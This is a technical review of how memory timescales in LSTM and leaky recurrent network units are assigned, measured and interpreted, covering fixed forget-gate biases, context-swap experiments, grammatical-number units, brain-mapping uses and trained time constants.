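In a layer of 1,150 units, a shape parameter of 0.56 gives about 98 units timescales above 100 steps, while a shape parameter of 1.4 gives only one or two units timescales that long. The comparison is imperfect because the first shape describes assigned timescales and the second describes gate measurements. Still, the two shapes should be close if ordinary training produced the most useful spread of timescales. The difference suggests that training produces timescales that are too short, so a researcher who used the learned gates to estimate how far back useful information lies would underestimate the distance.

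Some of the imposed timescales are much longer than the training sequences. Ling, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *Exploring Temporal Sensitivity in the Brain Using Multi-timescale Language Models*, rebuilt the model and give its range as 0.17 to 360,000 words. Most training sequences were 70 words long, and about one layer-2 unit in ten has a longer timescale than that. The state carries over from one sequence to the next, but in the usual training method the error signal stops at the sequence boundary. The slowest units therefore had little training in what to store for use thousands of words later, even though their biases imply timescales that long.

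### Gains in predicting words

Fixing the biases lowered the model's perplexity, even though it left fewer parameters to train. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Occurrences of the word in the training text | Penn Treebank, standard | Penn Treebank, fixed biases | WikiText-2, standard | WikiText-2, fixed biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
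| Above 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 | 7.49 | 7.46 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 | 49.70 | 48.52 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 | 320.59 | 308.43 |
| Below 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 | 4,631.08 | 4,318.72 |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 | 69.88 | 68.08 |

The overall gain is just under 3% on both datasets. For the rarest words it is nearly 7%, and for the most common ones it is close to zero. The gain is larger than the variation between training runs. Over five runs on Penn Treebank, the standard model averaged 61.64 and the model with fixed biases 59.63, with standard errors of 0.28 and 0.18.

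The baseline was slightly weaker than the one Merity and colleagues had published, which reached 58.8. When Mahto and colleagues repeated the comparison with the older software version that Merity's team had used, the standard model reached 58.98 and the fixed-bias model 57.58. In that run, the most common words were slightly harder to predict with fixed biases (6.79) than with the standard model (6.59).

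*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* explains why its model gained most on rare words by citing earlier work by Khandelwal and colleagues, who found that common words depend mostly on the immediate context and rare words on more distant context. A model with more slow units should therefore help most with rare words. This explanation is reasonable, but the perplexity results don't show which units were responsible, or how much of the gain came from the inverse gamma distribution rather than from having more slow units in general.

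A further experiment used the Dyck-2 grammar, an artificial language of balanced strings of round and square brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and any number of completed pairs can stand between the two. The network with imposed timescales again did better than the standard one. The experimenter knows exactly which earlier symbol matters in this language, but has to guess the relevant distance in ordinary text.

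### From gates to cell contents to predictions

Mahto and colleagues averaged each layer-2 unit's forget-gate values over test text and converted each average to a timescale. These timescales correlated strongly with the assigned ones.

Freezing the biases makes a correlation between bias-implied and gate-measured timescales likely even before training. The weights are initialized close to zero, so every gate starts almost exactly where its bias puts it, and training would have to build up large weights to move it far from there. A unit with T = 1,000 has a forget bias of 6.9, so the input and feedback terms would have to add up to −6.9 just to bring its gate down to 0.5. The gradient is also very weak for such a slow unit. The correlation confirms that the method controls the gates as intended, but it is much weaker evidence about networks with trainable biases. For those, a researcher would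 have to compare the two timescales of each unit after training.

The second step measures the contents of the cells, which the biases determine less directly. Mahto and colleagues replaced one word in the input with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the cell state differed k words later, relative to the state's overall size. They sorted the layer-2 units by assigned timescale and plotted the difference for groups of 100 units. On both datasets, the difference faded more slowly in groups with longer assigned timescales.

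This test accounts for continuing input and feedback between units, which the free-input formula leaves out. It supports the ranking of the groups, but a correct ranking does not mean that a unit assigned a timescale of 300 holds a trace for 300 words, and the test sequences were only 70 words long.

The same measurement shows that a standard network's timescales can be unpredictable. On Penn Treebank, the trace of a changed word faded more slowly in layer 1 of the standard model than in layer 2. On WikiText-2, it faded more slowly in layer 2, as it did on both datasets in the model with fixed biases.

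For the third step, they divided layer 2 into 23 groups of 50 units by assigned timescale, set the output of one group at a time to zero, and recomputed the perplexity for words of different frequencies. On Penn Treebank, removing units with timescales of roughly 20 to 300 words hurt predictions of rare words the most. Removing units with timescales of 5 to 10 words mostly affected words of medium frequency, and removing the fastest units, with timescales below 1 word, mostly affected the most common words. The results on WikiText-2 were similar.

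This is causal evidence that units with different assigned timescales have different functions. The experiment did not causally test the timescales themselves, because it varied the frequency of the predicted word, not how far back the information needed to predict it was. For instance, predicting rare words may depend on the general topic of a passage, and a slow unit that averages over recent words would help with that even if it stored no particular distant word. Vo, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A unifying computational account of temporal context effects in language*, trained simple classifiers on the units of a similar model. According to Ling and colleagues' summary, parts of speech were easiest to read from units with word- and sentence-level timescales, and topics from units with paragraph-level timescales.

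Setting a very slow unit's output to zero can also do damage even if the unit carries no information about the text. The output may stay near a constant value that later layers have learned to rely on, so removing it would disturb them. Replacing each output with its average would avoid this problem. To test directly whether slow units carry information over long distances, an experimenter could change a word 100 positions back and check whether switching off those units removes the word's effect on the prediction.

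### Averaging gate values

Mahto and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of gate values, which is a safe basis for a timescale if the gate barely changes. Their plots suggest that some slow units meet this condition. In a group of ten units with assigned timescales averaging 362 words, their mean gate value stayed close to 1 throughout a test sentence.

Suppose a unit occasionally resets. Its forget gate is 0.99 on 95% of tokens and 0.01 on the other 5%, and its bias alone would give 0.99.

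| Method | Retention factor | Timescale (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias alone | 0.99 | 99.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of gate values | 0.941 | 16.4 |
| Geometric mean of gate values | 0.787 | 4.2 |

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, here 0.95 · ln 0.99 + 0.05 · ln 0.01 = −0.240.

The fraction of content left after k steps is the product of k gate values. If the gate values are independent, the expected product is their arithmetic mean raised to the power k, which after 20 steps is 0.941^20, or 30%. The logarithm of the product is a sum, so its average is k times the average logarithm of a gate value, whether or not the gate values are independent. Exponentiating that average gives 0.8% after 20 steps.

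The unit goes 20 steps without a reset 36% of the time, and then 82% of the content is left. Otherwise less than 1% is left. The arithmetic mean averages these two outcomes, giving a level of retention that the unit never shows. The geometric mean corresponds to exactly one reset, the average number in 20 steps.

The independence assumption also matters, because resets in real text may follow a pattern, such as occurring at the ends of sentences. If the unit resets on every 20th token, its gate values have the same distribution as before, but every stretch of 20 steps contains a reset and only 0.8% of the content survives. If the resets instead come in runs of five, once every 100 tokens, most stretches of 20 steps contain none and an average of 62% survives. The arithmetic mean of the gate values is 0.941 in both cases, which gives an estimate of 30%. Estimating a timescale from gate values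 therefore requires their order as well as their distribution, unless the gate is nearly constant.

### Assigned timescales as a measure of the brain

Because the units come with labels, neuroscientists can use them to ask how much context different parts of the brain respond to. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable multi-timescale models for predicting fMRI responses to continuous natural speech*, did this with brain scans of six people listening to 27 spoken stories. They fed the same stories to an LSTM with the fixed biases described above, and fitted a regression that predicted the activity of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, from the activity of the LSTM's units. They then gave each voxel v a timescale of its own:

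T_v = exp( Σ w_p² · ln T_p / Σ w_p² )

T_p is the assigned timescale of unit p, and w_p is its weight in the regression. T_v is a geometric mean of the assigned timescales, weighted toward the units that matter most for predicting the voxel.

The resulting maps show short timescales in the auditory cortex and longer ones towards the inferior parietal cortex and the front of the prefrontal cortex. This broadly agrees with earlier experiments in which people heard stories with the words, sentences or paragraphs in scrambled order. Across the cortex, the model explained about as much brain activity as the alternatives Jain and colleagues tried, so they present ease of interpretation as its main advantage.

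The reliability of the maps depends on the timescales assigned to the units, because the formula combines these values and doesn't measure any timescales. A voxel whose weight is split equally between units with T = 3 and T = 1,000 gets a timescale of 55 words, even if no unit with a timescale near 55 words helps to predict it. Equal weights on all units in layer 2 give a timescale of about 5.4 words, which reflects only the chosen distribution of assigned timescales.

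Jain and colleagues also used the assigned timescales in preprocessing. Several words occur during each scan, so they had to convert each unit's word-by-word activity into a continuous signal, and they set the interpolation width from the unit's assigned timescale. They did this to avoid a problem with the older method, which made slow units follow the rate of speech, but it also means the difference between fast and slow signals comes partly from the preprocessing.

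The paper's 2020 NeurIPS reviewers raised related doubts. One objected that a brain region's timescale has no ground truth, which makes it hard to say that one method estimates it better than another. Another pointed out that most LSTM units had short timescales in both example voxels, including the supposedly slow one. In a 2023 open review of the later study by Vo, Jain and colleagues, a reviewer asked how much of the timescale effect comes from the predetermined distribution and how much from the structure of language.

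Ling and colleagues checked the labels more directly. They trained a model of the same design and measured how well each layer-2 unit's output correlated with its own output up to 20 words later, while the model read the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For units with assigned timescales below 7.4 words, the correlation fell towards zero as the delay grew and as the assigned timescale became shorter, which is what we would expect from the labels. For the roughly 392 units with assigned timescales between 7.4 and 7,000 words, the correlation stayed around 0.6 at every delay.

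If a unit with T = 7.4 simply leaked and received unrelated inputs, its correlation after 20 words would be about 0.07. With T = 7,000, it would be above 0.99. Yet the measured curves did not separate units whose labels differ almost a thousandfold. The output gate, which Ling and colleagues' measurement includes, may partly explain this. It can change from word to word and lower the correlation immediately, even while the cell changes slowly. Longer delays might also separate the units better. Over 20 words, the labels are useful for distinguishing fast units from one another but much less useful for distinguishing slow ones.

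In their main experiment, they reversed the direction of the brain analysis and predicted the units' activity from electrical recordings of 19 listeners. Here too, the assigned timescales fit the results best for the fast units. For units with timescales between 2.7 and 7.4 words, prediction was above chance for most of the period from two seconds before a word to two seconds after it. For units below 1.2 words, it was above chance only from 0.18 seconds before to 0.79 seconds after. Units between 7.4 and 7,000 words were predictable for only about 0.36 seconds after the word began, although Ling and colleagues had expected longer timescales to give longer periods. Prediction was not significant for units above 7,000 words, which is unsurprising for a chapter of about 2,100 words.

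Slow decay may also be the wrong model for how the brain drops old context. In *Constructing and forgetting temporal context in the human cerebral cortex*, Chien and Honey (2020) found that regions that integrate information slowly can still forget it quickly, whereas a unit with a fixed timescale would do both slowly. Their data fitted a model in which surprising input can reset the context. The model of Vo, Jain and colleagues reproduced many known effects of context on brain activity, but the open review singles out its failure to reproduce this forgetting result.

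An overlapping group of researchers later built resets into the LSTM itself. Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021), in *Slower is Better*, replaced the usual forget gate with one that depends on n, the number of steps since the unit's last reset:

f = ((n + 1) / n)^(−p)

Multiplying these factors leaves (n + 1)^(−p) of the content after n steps, so each unit now follows a power law by itself. With p = 0.3, about 20% is left after 200 steps, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary unit with a constant gate of 0.97. The unit has no single timescale, because its forgetting slows as the content gets older. A separate learned gate controls when n resets. On character-level text from Penn Treebank, the gain over a standard LSTM was small, at 1.420 against 1.426 bits per character.

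In a copy task with a wait of 200 steps, most of the 128 units reset constantly, and only about a fifth held their state until the network had to reproduce the symbols. These units also tended to have small values of p, so the decay parameter carried some information about their role. But Chien and colleagues identified them by when they reset. Switching these units off first reduced accuracy faster than switching off units at random.

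## Timescales of LSTM units measured by swapping the context

Fixing a unit's biases assigns it a timescale in advance. In an ordinary LSTM, training sets the biases, so researchers have to measure how long a unit depends on earlier text. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) did this in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* without using the gate parameters. They changed the text before a passage and recorded how long the change affected each unit's activation, which gives an activation-measured timescale.

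### The procedure

The method comes from a brain-imaging study in which Chien and Honey compared two groups who took in the same part of a story after different openings, and measured how long each brain region took to respond alike in both groups. For language models, Chien and colleagues took long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina* and cut each one at a comma followed by "and". The model reads the second part, the shared segment, once after its true beginning and again after random segments from elsewhere in the novel. The shared segment is the same in both conditions, so any difference in a unit's activation during it must come from the earlier text.

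They averaged the absolute difference at each word of the shared segment and fitted a logistic curve to the result:

Y(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + d

In this formula, x counts words from the start of the shared segment, L is the height of the curve, k its steepness, x₀ its midpoint and d the level at which it flattens. The unit's timescale is the time the curve takes to fall to half its maximum, rounded up to a whole word. For a difference that fades exponentially to zero, this is the half-life, so a reported 3 words corresponds to T = 4.3 and a reported 7 words to T = 10. Unlike an exponential, the logistic curve can describe a unit that keeps its context for several words and then drops it.

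Chien and colleagues applied the procedure to the top layer of two published models. The first is a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues trained on Wikipedia for *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). The second is a character-level LSTM with three layers of 1,024 units. Both models read the same 77 sentences, each with more than ten words before the cut and more than 25 after it. The word model had not been tuned on novels, so Chien and colleagues kept only sentences that it predicted reasonably well, with a mean perplexity below 200.

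The length of the shared segment limits the timescales the method can measure. The printed formula sets the target level at (Y(0) − Y(24))/2, where Y(24) is the difference 24 words in. This is half the starting value only if the difference has vanished by then, which it won't have in a slow unit. A unit that simply leaks, with T = 99.5 and a half-life of 69 words, still has 79% of its difference after 24 words. The printed formula then puts the target at 11% of the starting value, which an exponential curve reaches after 222 words. The midpoint between the starting and final values, another possible reading of "half-maximum", comes after only 11 words. Neither is close to 69, and anything beyond the last measured word would have to be extrapolated from the fitted logistic curve. The method can identify such a unit as slow, but its estimate of the unit's timescale means little.

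### Mostly fast units

| | Word-level LSTM | Character-level LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement contexts per sentence | 30 | 25 |
| Units with a usable curve | 635 of 650 | 1,012 of 1,024 |
| Fast units | about 70% below 3 words | over 63% below 3 characters |
| Slow units | about 13% above 7 words | under 15% above 10 characters |

Most units lost nearly all trace of the earlier text within one or two words in the word model and a few letters in the character model. Some slow units in the word model still showed a large difference after more than 20 words, and in the slowest character-model unit the difference took 50 characters to fall to half its maximum. Higher layers kept the context longer than lower layers.

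The ranking of units is fairly stable. When Chien and colleagues repeated the measurement with 500 Wikipedia sentences, the timescales correlated with those from the novel at r = 0.82. Cutting sentences after the 15th word rather than at the conjunction gave r = 0.83, although a few units' timescales became noticeably longer or shorter. In each comparison, one set of timescales accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other. Since most units have short timescales, the few with long ones probably have a large influence on both correlations.

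Chien and colleagues also found few slow units in two further models that they trained themselves, a word-level LSTM with 100 units per layer and a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Training lengthened some timescales, at least in the GRU, which had more slow units after 30 epochs (passes through the training text) than after about ten. It also predicted text much better after 30 epochs.

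### Two units that store grammatical number

The function of most slow units is unknown, but Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues had already worked out what three units of the word model do. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), they studied how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. In "the boy near the cars greets", the model has to remember that "boy" is singular while it reads the plural "cars". They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and checked how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

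Two units in the second layer stood out. Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural, and unit 988 when it is singular.

| Beginning of the sentence | Unit removed | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy, unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 776 | 99.3% | 79.2% |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 988 | 98.7% | 82% |
| the boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
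| the boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Ten other units encode grammatical number, but they switch to the number of each new noun, which is enough when nothing comes between the subject and the verb.

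This is close to a causally tested timescale, because the sentences vary how far the model has to carry a known piece of information. In the last two rows, the model has to carry the subject's number across four words before predicting the verb. But the drop is larger when another noun intervenes than when only adverbs do, so protection from interference matters as well as distance.

The gate values show how the two units do this. At the subject, the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate lets the new number in. Between subject and verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate closes almost completely. Lakretz and colleagues traced much of this control to unit 1150, a "syntax unit" whose activity rises between subject and verb and drops right afterwards. Its weights into the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming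 weight, and its weights into their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. The number units therefore keep their content for as long as another unit detects an unfinished clause, and their forget-gate biases are only one of the summed terms that determine how long they keep it.

In the context-swap measurement, both number units had timescales of about 3 words and ranked 129th slowest of 635 units. The syntax unit had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th. By this measure, all three are among the slower units, but Lakretz and colleagues found that the number units were necessary over distances longer than 3 words.

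The mismatch may come from where the sentences were cut. A new clause often begins after a comma followed by "and", and its subject overwrites the stored number within a few words. A timescale of 3 words may then reflect how soon the next subject arrives, rather than how long the unit could hold a number if the sentence required it. Cutting sentences between the subject and its verb would test this, but Chien and colleagues did not report such a test for the number units.

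### The effect of a full stop

Chien and colleagues also tested a cut at the end of a sentence. They took 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from *Anna Karenina*, replaced the first sentence of each pair with random ones, and measured how long the replacement affected each unit during the second sentence. For most units, the timescale fell to nearly zero. Earlier text had almost no effect after a full stop, even on units that it had affected for many words after a comma.

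The two experiments used the same trained model, so its weights and biases were identical. A formula that uses only the bias gives each unit a single timescale, which cannot describe both cases, but gate values that vary with the input can. Suppose a unit's forget gate is 0.95 on ordinary words and 0.02 on a full stop. Over ten ordinary words, the unit keeps 60% of its content. If one of the ten tokens is a full stop, it keeps 1.3%. The unit has a half-life of 13.5 words inside a sentence and almost no memory across sentences, and this difference comes entirely from the weights that connect the gate to its inputs.

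Chien and colleagues did not report gate values at the full stop, so this mechanism is likely but not confirmed. New content could instead overwrite the old, or other units could stop feeding the old content back. The test also does not separate the effect of the full stop from that of the next sentence's opening words, and either could trigger the reset.

They concluded that LSTM units tend to reset at the beginning of a sentence. The training data suggest a narrower conclusion. Gulordava and colleagues shuffled their 90 million words of Wikipedia text sentence by sentence before training. The sentence before a full stop was therefore a random one and almost useless for predicting the next, so the model had every reason to learn to discard it. (The Wikipedia test set is likewise a collection of unrelated sentences, which is why Chien and colleagues could run the full-stop test only on the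 novel.)

LSTMs trained on running text behave differently. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained the kind of model that Merity and colleagues had published on two datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and cut off its context at various distances in testing. Perplexity was within about 1% of its full-context value once the model had 150 words of context on Penn Treebank or 250 on WikiText-2. Sentences average 21 to 24 words, so this context spans roughly seven to ten sentences, and the networks must carry information across many full stops. The distance hardly changed when Khandelwal and colleagues varied the model's size or the number of steps over which training backpropagates the error.

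This result also shows that a typical unit's timescale is a poor guide to how much context the whole network uses. Mahto and colleagues examined a trained Penn Treebank model in which the great majority of units had short timescales, as measured from their gates, yet a model of the same design used about 150 words of context. The slowest units in the first model had timescales of about that length, so a small minority of units could supply the long context, possibly with help from feedback among faster units.

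Training Gulordava and colleagues' model on unshuffled text and repeating the full-stop experiment would directly test the shuffling explanation. More recent work on Transformers suggests that the boundary would still have some effect. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, tested GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100-word passages. They left only the last 1 to 20 words intact, removed or scrambled the rest, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next word changed. The change dropped sharply once the intact words covered the whole current sentence. This boundary effect nearly disappeared when they deleted the last punctuation mark. In English text, when the boundary was a comma and a conjunction, the effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2, which fits the contrast between "and" and a full stop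 in the LSTM.

These models show a boundary effect even though they learn from whole documents and have no decaying state, so the effect doesn't require shuffled sentences or recurrence. It is milder in these models, since words in earlier sentences still changed their predictions, whereas most units of the shuffled-text LSTM kept almost no information from earlier sentences.

Measuring the effects of boundaries and distance separately would be more informative than assigning each unit a single timescale. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, replaced one word at a time in sequences of five 12-word sentences. For every pair of positions, they recorded how much a change at the first position altered each unit's response at the second. The resulting grid for each unit distinguishes a decline with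 distance from a drop at a boundary. In the early layers of GPT-2, a word's influence depended mainly on distance. In later layers, it also fell at the boundary between sentences, even though they had removed all punctuation and capital letters. Liu and Ding found almost no boundary effect without punctuation, but they measured the model's predictions rather than its internal units.

The word-swap procedure needs only a model's activations, so it would also work on an LSTM. On the word model, it could show which units lose their content gradually and which hold it until the sentence ends. Brains may show a similar mixture. In *Open reviews*, the reviewer of the study by Vo, Jain and colleagues points to work by Chang and colleagues, in which the model that best explained the timing of brain responses to stories accumulated information gradually and flushed it at boundaries.

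### Word identity and word order

Chien and colleagues also ran the experiment with the context's words shuffled instead of replacing the context. Most units had similar timescales under shuffling and replacement, but some, almost all of them slow, had longer timescales under replacement. The researchers took this to mean that these units hold context for longer when it forms a coherent sequence of words.

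The result also fits nearly the opposite interpretation. A shuffled context contains the same words as the original, so a unit that slowly averaged over the topic of a passage would end up in much the same state after either one. Any difference would come mainly from the recent words, whose order the unit might also register, and would fade quickly. An unrelated context would also change the topic, and that difference would last. We would therefore expect such a unit to show a longer timescale when the context is replaced than when it is shuffled.

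Khandelwal and colleagues' results favour this interpretation for long distances. Shuffling words within a 20-word stretch barely affected their models' predictions if the stretch lay more than 20 words back. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had no effect, but replacing those distant words with random text increased the loss. However, their tests covered 300 words of context, while Chien and colleagues measured within single sentences, where word order matters much more. Comparing how large the difference is and how fast it fades under shuffling and under replacement would help to distinguish the two interpretations.

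### Removing the slowest units

To find out what slow units do in the network, Chien and colleagues looked at the weights from each unit to the input and forget gates of the others. Slower units had a larger number of unusually strong weights to these gates in both the word model (r = 0.31) and the character model (r = 0.24). In the word model, the syntax unit had the most.

Chien and colleagues then picked out two groups of units. Nine "controller" units, many with medium or long timescales, form a densely connected cluster among the strongest weights. Ten "integrator" units have the longest timescales in the network, but their outgoing weights resemble the average pattern. The researchers removed each group separately and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell, compared with removing the same number of random units from the same layer. The effect sizes below are Cohen's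 d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Negative values mean that removing the group did more damage than removing random units.

| Units removed | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | −4.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 integrators | 2.50 | −0.34 |

Removing the slowest units therefore did less harm overall than removing random ones, but slightly more harm on sentence-final words, where more context is available. The p-value for that second effect is 0.017, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons in the table. The controllers, which were selected by their connections rather than their timescales, mattered much more for predictions in general.

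The large values of d also need some care, because the standard deviation describes variation between 100 batches of 1,000 words each, and averaging over so many words makes it small. A d of −4.85 shows that removing the controllers did more harm very consistently, but even a tiny change in probability could produce it. The test also varies the position of the predicted word, not its distance from the information it depends on, so it has much the same limitation as Mahto and colleagues' ablation by assigned timescale.

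The pattern of connections did not generalise well, so the division into controllers and integrators so far describes only one trained model. Timescale and the number of strong weights were unrelated in the 100-unit LSTM (r = −0.05) and slightly negatively related in the GRU (r = −0.10). Chien and colleagues found integrator-like units in the small LSTM but not in the GRU or the character model. The small LSTM and the GRU both predicted text much less well than the original model, with perplexities of 99 and 118 against about 52, so weaker training may partly explain this.

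### Limits of the method and the missing comparison with biases

A context swap shows how long earlier text influences a unit, but not where the network stores the information. A unit may lose information quickly on its own but still differ between the two conditions because other units keep passing it the old context. To test for this, an experimenter could copy the unit's state from one condition into the other at the start of the shared segment. If the difference soon returned, the information would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

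The half-maximum can also miss a long memory. A unit that loses 60% of its difference at the first shared word and keeps the other 40% for the rest of the sentence would count as fast, because its difference falls below half the starting value after one word. It is also hard to measure the timescale of a unit that responds only to something rare, such as quotation marks, because most of the 77 sentences will provide no evidence of how long the unit retains that information.

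The measured timescale can also depend on which part of the unit the experimenter records. Chien and colleagues refer in some places to cell-state activations and in others to hidden-unit activations. The hidden activation passes through the output gate, so a closed gate can hide content that the cell still holds.

Chien and colleagues did not compare their timescales with the forget-gate biases of the same units. The trained word model and their analysis code are public, so the comparison would only require converting 635 biases to half-lives and plotting them against the measured values. A strong rank correlation would support using biases to find slow units in normally trained LSTMs, at least within sentences. The number units may be exceptions, because a signal from another unit holds their forget gates open.

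No later study seems to have made this comparison for an LSTM that learned its own biases. The closest is *A unifying computational account of temporal context effects in language*, in which Vo, Jain and colleagues, including Chien, simulated Chien and Honey's experiment using their network with assigned timescales. According to the open review, they also repeated the analysis with units grouped by assigned timescale. Because the biases in that network were fixed, even a close match would not show what happens when the biases are learned.

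## Trained time constants and slow activity in leaky recurrent networks

Timescales implied by parameters are easier to compare with measured ones in leaky networks than in LSTMs, because each unit has a single trained time constant τ that no gate changes from step to step. Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on memory tasks in *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum*. Some could keep track of 100 digits although their average τ was close to its minimum of one step, so their memory had to come from the connections between units.

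### How two fast units produce a slow mode

Let a and b be two leaky units with τ = 2. Each keeps half of its activity per step, which implies a timescale of 1.4 steps. Each also receives the other's activity with a weight of 0.9, which the leak scales by 1/τ to 0.45. Without the nonlinearity and without further input,

a_t = 0.5 · a_(t−1) + 0.45 · b_(t−1)

b_t = 0.5 · b_(t−1) + 0.45 · a_(t−1)

Adding the two lines shows that the sum a + b is multiplied by 0.95 at each step, and subtracting them shows that the difference a − b is multiplied by 0.05. The pair therefore has two modes with timescales of 19.5 and 0.33 steps, and neither matches the 1.4 steps that τ implies. If an input sets a to 1 and b to 0, both units are at about 0.30 ten steps later, whereas a unit on its own would have decayed from 1 to 0.001.

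The slow mode depends on both units. Switching off either one breaks the loop, and the other returns to a timescale of 1.4 steps. Mutual inhibition also produces a slow mode, as mutual excitation does. With weights of −0.9, the difference between the two units' activities decays slowly, while their sum decays quickly.

For a positive weight w, the slow mode's timescale is approximately τ/(1 − w). Zeraati and colleagues' review gives the general version for linear networks, in which each mode's timescale is the shared time constant divided by the size of the (negative) real part of its eigenvalue. The timescale is so sensitive to w that raising w from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. At w = 1 the activity never fades, and above 1 it grows without limit.

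*Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) traces the idea that fast neurons can sustain slow activity by exciting one another to Hebb's work of 1949. In *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) worked out how training can create a slow mode. They gave every unit of a linear network the same fixed time constant of 1 and trained the network to output a fading sum of its past inputs. When the recurrent weights started small, training pulled a single eigenvalue of the weight matrix away from the rest until its mode decayed at the required rate. For a target timescale of 5, this eigenvalue ends at 0.8. When the initial weights were larger and the target was within the range of timescales that the network already had, training left the recurrent weights almost unchanged and combined many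 existing modes. The time constants were the same in both cases, so a reader could not have inferred from them the target timescale or how the network reached it.

### Two memory tasks and two curricula

Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used networks of 500 leaky units. Each unit has its own trainable time constant τ, which is at least 1, and no direct connection to itself. A unit with τ = 1 keeps none of its previous activity, so any memory must depend on connections between units. The input is a random binary sequence, given one digit per step, and the network has to answer at every step.

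In the N-parity task, the network reports whether the last N digits contain an odd or even number of ones. In the N-delayed match-to-sample task, it reports whether the current digit equals the one N − 1 steps earlier. Both require the network to keep the last N digits in order, because later answers also depend on them. Parity is harder, since the network also has to combine all N digits, and one wrong digit reverses the answer.

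Training networks directly on a large N was difficult above about N = 10, so the researchers used two curricula that start at N = 2 and increase N by one whenever accuracy reaches 98%.

- **Single-head.** The network trains only on the current N. It loses the ability to solve smaller N, and retraining its output weights does not restore it.
- **Multi-head.** Each new N gets its own set of output weights, called a head, and the network keeps training on all earlier values of N at the same time.

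Training stopped after 1,000 passes through the data, after three days, or when the network solved N = 101.

### Estimating a timescale from autocorrelation

Khajehabdollahi and colleagues measured how slowly each unit's activity changes inside the trained network. They fed the network random digits for 100,000 steps. Because the input was random, slow activity could not simply reflect a slowly changing input. They then computed each unit's autocorrelation, the correlation between its activity at one step and its activity k steps later, and averaged it over ten runs.

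They then fitted two curves to each unit's autocorrelation, a single exponential and a sum of two exponentials. On a logarithmic scale, the first is a straight line, while the second starts steeply and then flattens. They attribute the steep part to the unit's own τ and the shallow part to the network. They chose the curve with the lower Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2p − 2 ln L for a model with p fitted parameters and likelihood L. The second curve therefore had to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameters. When they chose the second curve, they used the slower of its two timescales as the unit's network-mediated timescale. Otherwise, they set the network-mediated timescale equal to τ. Using a stricter criterion, the BIC, gave the same choice for more than 95% of units.

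The pair of units above shows what such a fit can recover. If independent random noise drives both units, the autocorrelation of either one is

0.91 · 0.95^k + 0.09 · 0.05^k

The shallow part correctly gives the slow mode's 19.5 steps. But the steep part gives 0.33 steps, not the 1.4 that τ implies, because the connection changes both modes. In a large network with only a few slow modes, most other modes may decay at close to the leak's rate, which would make the steep part a better guide to τ.

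Fitting an exponential to the autocorrelation of a short recording systematically underestimates the timescale. Zeraati, Engel and Levina (2022) showed this with simulated processes of known timescale in *A flexible Bayesian framework for unbiased estimation of timescales*. One cause is that the researcher has to subtract the recording's average, and in a short recording this average follows the slow fluctuations and removes part of them. For a process with timescale T and a recording of n steps, this lowers the autocorrelation by roughly 2T/n at every delay. With 1,000 steps, a true timescale of 100 would be estimated at about 70, and a timescale of 20 at about 19. The bias makes slow and fast units look more alike than they are. Averaging over several short recordings does not help, because each has the same bias.

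At 100,000 steps the bias is negligible for timescales of tens of steps, so it should not affect the fits of Khajehabdollahi and colleagues. The autocorrelation formula and the range of delays can still affect the result. *Estimating fMRI timescale maps* points out that a common formula shrinks the values at long delays towards zero. Fitting too many long delays, where the values are mostly noise, can also distort the estimate. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* therefore uses delays of only up to five seconds from ten-minute recordings.

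### Long memory with short time constants

| | Single-head | Multi-head |
|---|---|---|
| Largest N, parity | about 35 | 100 or more |
| Largest N, delayed match-to-sample | about 90 | 100 or more |
| Average τ as N grows | rises | falls towards 1 |
| Average network-mediated timescale as N grows | rises | rises, then levels off |
| Effect of fixing every τ at 1 | solves only smaller N | no loss |
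| Average τ of the 20 slowest units at N = 30 | 5.28 | 1.95 |

In the single-head networks, τ is longer for longer tasks, as the usual reading predicts. Networks trained without a curriculum had similar time constants over the range of N they could learn. However, even the slowest single-head units decay too fast to store a digit on their own for the whole task. A unit with τ = 5.28 keeps 81% of its activity per step and so only 0.2% after 29 steps, which means recurrent connections must contribute to the memory in these networks too.

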